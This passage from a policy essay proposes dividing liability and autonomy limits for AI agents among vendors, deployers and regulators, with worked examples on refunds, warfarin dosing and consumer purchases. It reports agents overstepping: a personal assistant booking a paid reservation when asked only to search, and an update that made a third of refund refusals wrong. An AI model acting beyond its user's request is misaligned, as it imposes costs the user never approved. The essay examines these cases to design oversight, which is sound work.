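Shavell's 1983 model shows how liability and regulation can work together and affect each other. In his numerical example, firms could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, and the regulator can't tell which firms are the most dangerous. With regulation alone, the best rule requires every firm to spend about $86 on care. If firms can also be sued, and each has $80,000 in assets and a 90 per cent chance of facing a lawsuit, the best legal minimum falls to $70, because the risk of a lawsuit leads the more dangerous firms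 to spend more than the minimum. If each firm has $60,000 and the chance of a lawsuit is 50 per cent, the best minimum returns to $86 and liability adds nothing.

The law can therefore require less where victims are likely to recover their losses. For agents, it could list a few actions that always need a person's approval, and others that need approval only until someone independent of the vendor has shown that the agent can do them safely. The rules could then relax as agents improve. An action belongs on one of the lists if a mistake could cost more than the firm can pay, or if victims are unlikely to notice the mistake or sue.

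Vendors would build these rules into their products as upper limits and add limits of their own based on failures they had seen. They would also tell customers about a new model or a change in permissions before it took effect, and report serious incidents. Vogel, who heads the AI governance organisation EqualAI, cites a public record of 59 incidents with agents since July 2025. The median incident took 70 days to come to light, and security controls detected only 11 of the 59. A vendor that learned of a fault from one shop could warn the other 999.

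Deployers would grant autonomy below the ceilings, or set tighter limits. They would keep dated records of each increase in an agent's autonomy, the evidence for it and the later checks, and would tell customers about any mistake that had cost them money. According to *Acting with AI* (2026), missing evidence isn't neutral if the developer or deployer controlled the logs. A court could presume that a missing log would have helped the victim, so that firms would gain nothing by failing to keep logs.

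*Delegation Rights* (2026) similarly divides responsibility for personal agents. The provider is responsible when an agent exceeds the authority it was given, and the account holder is responsible for knowingly overriding required warnings. The proposal would also allow a requirement that providers of high-risk agents carry insurance or post a bond, which would help when a company couldn't otherwise pay.

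### Three trials

These are the likely results if one party decides alone, compared with the divided arrangement:

| Agent | Deployer or user alone | Vendor alone | Regulator alone | Divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays and refuses refunds | Does both alone, too early | Same limit in every shop | Clerk approves many harmless payments | Shop decides on payments, but refusals need an outside test |
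| Changes medication doses | Acts alone after six weeks | Acts alone once the pooled record looks good | Doctor approves every change | Doctor approves until an outside trial supports more |
| Buys for a consumer | Buys freely after a few successes | Default that suits the vendor | User approves every purchase | Buys alone only within the user's stated item and price |

#### Refunds

For small payments, the arrangement leaves the decision with the shop. The law wouldn't need to set a minimum number of drafts. If the shop had to find and repay every customer who lost money, its own break-even rate would fall from 1.25 to 0.5 per cent, and it would have a reason to wait for 600 drafts.

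Refusals are different because the shop can gain from them and many customers give up. They would go on the second list, so an agent could refuse claims alone only after its current version had passed an outside test. Reviewing 600 test refusals at $1 each would cost $600 per version, plus the tester's fee. A vendor with 1,000 customers could recover the $600 by charging each 60 cents. The update that applied the 30-day limit to faulty goods made almost a third of refusals wrong, so a test that included such claims would almost certainly have caught the error before any customer did.

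#### Medication doses

Suppose a clinic's agent adjusts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, after each patient's blood test. Too much can cause dangerous bleeding, and too little can let a clot form. The agent changes 1,000 doses a month, a doctor's review of each change costs $10, and a serious mistake does $50,000 of harm on average. The reviews are worth their cost unless the agent makes a serious mistake in fewer than one in 5,000 changes. Establishing that would take about 15,000 changes, or 15 months, without a serious mistake.

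The clinic may expect to pay for only a tenth of the harm, because bleeding and clots have many causes and patients may never connect them with the agent. Shavell cites this difficulty in tracing harm as a reason to regulate health risks. Based on its own figures, the clinic concludes that 1,500 changes are enough, so it lets the agent act alone after six weeks instead of 15 months.

A vendor with 50 such clinics could collect 15,000 changes in nine days. That is much better evidence, but it includes only the mistakes somebody noticed. A fault in the agent could also hurt patients at all 50 clinics before the vendor found it.

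Under the divided arrangement, a doctor would approve every change until an outside trial had shown that the agent was safe for that drug and those patients. Reviewing 15,000 changes would cost $150,000, or $3,000 for each of the 50 clinics. The vendor would limit the size of each change and report serious bleeding. A clinic whose blood results often arrived late could keep requiring a doctor's approval even after a successful trial. Utah is stricter in its trial of prescription renewals, where the AI may not change a dose.

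#### Shopping

With a personal agent, the user grants the autonomy and often suffers the loss. Vogel describes an investor, Jason Yeh, who asked his AI assistant, Instinct, to find open dinner reservations. It booked a table, and he had to pay a $200 cancellation fee. Few people would sue over $200, so the vendor has little to fear from the courts.

The user also has little evidence. An agent that makes twenty good purchases in a row could still have an error rate as high as 14 per cent. The vendor has far more data, but it may earn more when the agent completes a purchase. A rule requiring approval for every purchase would prevent Yeh's loss, but it would also stop an agent from buying a coat overnight when the price fell.

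Under the divided arrangement, the agent could buy something without asking only if the user had specified the item and a maximum price. The vendor would have to enforce those limits and pay for any purchase outside them. Yeh had asked only for a search, so the vendor would owe him $200. If he had confirmed the booking after a clear warning about the fee, he would pay it himself.

The limits wouldn't stop an agent from steering its user to a favoured shop. In May 2026, France's competition authority put 550 shopping questions to ChatGPT and Gemini. ChatGPT consulted Reddit for 87.4 per cent of the questions about finding a product but cited it in 1 per cent of the answers, according to PPC Land's *France flags lock-in risk*. The authority treats the test as illustrative, but the results suggest that a user who approves a purchase may not know how the agent chose it.

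### Can the rules keep up?

The Autorité de la concurrence's *AI agents* reports that most companies and institutions the French authority consulted said new models arrive faster than new rules can be written, and preferred a stable set of laws. The authority itself recommends fully enforcing existing law and trying non-binding guidance before new legislation.

Waiting doesn't avoid the problem, though. Existing rules generally assume that a person controls the technology, and *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that the link between control and responsibility can break when an AI system acts alone. The divided arrangement would stay useful longer than a rule about particular models, because paying money and changing a dose will still be recognisable actions when today's models are gone. New kinds of action would still appear, so a regulator would need the power to add them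 quickly for a limited time. The legislature could then keep each addition or let it lapse.

### Could vendors use safety limits to shut out rivals?

A duty to enforce ceilings could help the largest vendors keep competitors from reaching their customers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84 per cent of the world market for AI agents in May 2026, according to the Autorité de la concurrence's *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026). The authority warns that a company that owns both an agent and a popular service could favour its own agent or restrict other agents' access to the service. Users may also find it hard to switch agents, because their current one has built up a history of their preferences.

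Meta has already shown how a company might do this. PPC Land reports that in January 2026 Meta restricted rival AI chatbots on WhatsApp's business interface, which left its own assistant as the only one. The European Commission found that a fee Meta later introduced had the same effect. It then gave Meta five days to restore free access, according to Agence Europe's *Meta has five days to restore free access to its WhatsApp platform*.

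Android is a harder case because some of the security concerns are real. In July the European Commission ordered Google to let rival assistants act in apps on a user's behalf, for instance to book a taxi. Users should start to benefit in July 2027, according to its *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). But for five features, including control of other apps, Google may require rivals to get a certificate first. Google runs the certification or approves whoever does, and it appoints the body that hears appeals. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) criticises this because the Commission can't easily test conditions such as being "adequately hardened against key agentic risks".

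Others think the Commission asked for too much access. EPICENTER's *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), a briefing on the April draft, argues that opening Android's deepest features conflicts with an EU security law that allows only the minimum necessary access. The International Center for Law & Economics told the French authority that building AI into existing products may improve quality and reduce transaction costs.

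The best reply is to separate a vendor's power over its own agent from its power over other companies' agents. Google should be free to restrict Gemini as tightly as it likes. If it restricts a rival on Android, it should have to apply the same test to Gemini and record its reasons, and someone other than Google should appoint the appeals body. *Delegation Rights* similarly proposes holding a platform responsible if it favours its own agent and calls this security. Some disputes would remain, since Google would still know its own system better than any outside judge.

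Promoting an agent can also tie a shop to its vendor. If the shop switches agents, the old agent's 600 drafts are not evidence of how well the new one works, and the clerk has to start approving refunds again. The shop should keep the customers' messages and the correct decisions so it can test a new agent on them before switching. The Autorité de la concurrence wants users to be able to change agents without losing much information or functionality, and a right to export these records would help.

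### Small firms, borders and blame

A shop with 100 refunds a month can't assess an agent properly. Under the divided arrangement, it could keep the vendor's default, and the vendor would answer for mistakes the default allowed. Only a shop that loosened the default would need its own evidence. A vendor might respond with a default so strict that every customer had to loosen it, which would move the responsibility back to the shops. A regulator could detect this by asking what share of customers had changed the setting.

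National differences would raise costs for vendors. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) contrasts Singapore's guidance and American work on standards with the EU's legal requirements for human oversight. Countries could keep different lists of restricted actions and still agree on one format for logs, change notices and incident reports. The vendor would apply the list of the country where the affected person lived. That would be simple for a shop's agent that has delivery addresses but difficult for an agent that emails strangers.

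Shared duties can also let each company blame another. When Vogel's organisation had executives work through a simulated crisis, she found that vendor contracts didn't settle who was responsible for an agent's mistake and that people had "assumed rather than assigned" responsibility for oversight. Colorado's 2026 law partly addresses this problem. In discrimination cases over important decisions that automated systems influenced, it divides fault between developers and deployers according to how much each contributed (*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, 2026).

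A victim also needs to know whom to ask for compensation. A customer should be able to claim the whole amount from the shop, and a user of a personal agent should be able to claim it from the agent's vendor. The companies could then divide the bill according to which duty each had failed to meet.
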